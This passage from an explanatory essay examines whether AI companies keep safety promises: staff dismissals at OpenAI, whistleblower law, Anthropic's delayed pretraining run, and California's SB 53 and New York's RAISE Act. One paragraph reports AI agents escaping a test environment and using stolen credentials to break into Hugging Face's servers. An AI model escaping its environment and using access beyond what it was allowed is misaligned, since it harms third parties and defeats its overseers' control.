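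Five cases can't prove this. They are well known partly because the companies changed or broke their promises, while promises kept quietly get little attention. The companies' chief executives have also hardly changed, so the cases show that keeping the original leaders offers little protection, but not what a new chief executive would do. A leader who made a promise may feel especially entitled to decide that changed circumstances mean it no longer applies, and colleagues may find that leader harder to contradict than a successor.

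### Staff who object

Employees are often the first to know when a company is breaking a promise. The Google letter of 2018 shows that they can also force a company to make one. Their influence depends on being able to speak without losing their jobs or savings, and OpenAI's former exit agreements made that difficult. Kahn reported that departing employees had to sign a promise never to criticize the company, and that OpenAI could take back shares they had already earned if they broke that promise. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, was "genuinely embarrassed" by it and would fix it, and that the company had never used it.

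A harder case arose in October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The background was an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and it published a detailed report in late August.

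*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports the two sides' different accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It gave no further details. Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

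The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute, and both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people whose work embarrasses it. OpenAI also has a legitimate reason to protect secrets, since details of how its agents escaped could help an attacker. But if other employees can't tell which conversations are allowed, they will probably share less with evaluators than the company's rules permit.

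Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which drew on reporting by TechCrunch and CNBC, describes a letter the fired researchers sent to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory groups. They wrote that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak" in ways that had been integral to working there. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. Outside monitors depend on insiders who know where to look, so that promise could lose much of its value without any change in its wording.

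California now gives some of these employees legal protection. SB 53, a state law on the largest AI developers that took effect in January 2026, covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Employers may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and employees who suffer retaliation can sue.

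California's whistleblower protection for AI safety employees covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it does not name private evaluators such as METR. A researcher who tells METR too much may therefore have less protection than one who takes the same concern to the attorney general, even though METR can understand the technical details faster. Other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

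Companies can go further than the statute. Anthropic prohibits retaliation against staff who report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in 2026 it added reporting channels and a way to raise possible violations informally. But Anthropic can rewrite the scaling policy, and staff can only report breaches of the rules still in it. An employee who thought the company should have paused could have cited the 2023 version, but would find it much harder to point to a violation of the current one.

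### Anthropic's delayed training run

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better secure its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

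Along with delaying its next Claude model, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to help improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

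Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its duty to pause. This supports the company's claim that it had given up an unworkable rule rather than its caution. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a delay of a given length now means forgoing more progress than it used to. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though many things move share prices.

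But the pause depends on the judgment of the people now in charge, because Anthropic's current policy allows it but does not require it. A new chief executive who thought the security work was good enough could start training the next day, subject to the board, without breaking a promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that if the company ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop", but he sets no test for when that point would come. He also describes the recent measures as steps "we hope to formalize over time".

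In September, after Amodei first called for a slowdown, Karpf (2026) had asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei proposed to slow. A leading company can withstand a delay that a weaker one couldn't, and may also be the one to decide when the delay ends. Amodei's answer is to ask governments for laws that require risk assessments and independent testing, and that block the training or release of models whose capabilities have outrun their safeguards. That last rule would resemble Anthropic's 2023 promise, but it would apply to every company and an outsider would enforce it.

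### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act add

SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the most computationally demanding models. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers amended it in 2026 to match California's approach more closely. It imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027.

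These duties fall on the company, so they continue no matter who runs it. Under SB 53, a new chief executive must follow the published framework until the company changes it. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. It must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether it is following its framework. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours.

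The company may still rewrite nearly everything in the framework. Neither law sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop, or requires it to keep last year's thresholds. Suppose a company commits in its framework not to train a model until its security passes a certain test, and it is ready to train the model before it can pass. Training the model anyway would break the law, but the company could probably train it legally if it first replaced the test with an easier one and published a justification. Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 would have met the requirement to publish a justification, since the company published its reasons the same day.

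A company can also leave its more ambitious promises out of the document that the law covers. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets legal requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaking a promise in the voluntary policy would not automatically break the law, although a misleading statement about it might. OpenAI's pledge of computing power would have been enforceable under SB 53 only if the company had included it in its framework, in wording clear enough for a judge to tell whether OpenAI had kept it.

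Only the California attorney general can sue over the framework, for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. These sums are small for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the laws work mostly by exposing broken promises and letting an official demand an explanation. The Superalignment team had less recourse, because its members could complain only to the executives who were refusing them chips.

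### Federal pressure on the state laws

The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI but has not yet removed these two laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Pressure can also stop a bill before it passes. An advanced AI bill that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed in 2026 died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

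Congress could override the state laws by passing a federal one. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a House draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In exchange, AI companies would owe the public a duty of care, and the government could block unsafe models, whereas SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a release.

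Neither draft had become law when Amodei published his essay at the end of November. In it, he argued that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and would accept federal preemption only for matters that a federal law already covers.

As of early December 2026, SB 53 is in force and the RAISE Act is due to take effect in January. If Congress suspended both without requiring companies to publish and follow a safety framework, developers would still be subject to the EU's AI Act. But in the United States, a new chief executive could set aside a predecessor's framework without giving a reason.
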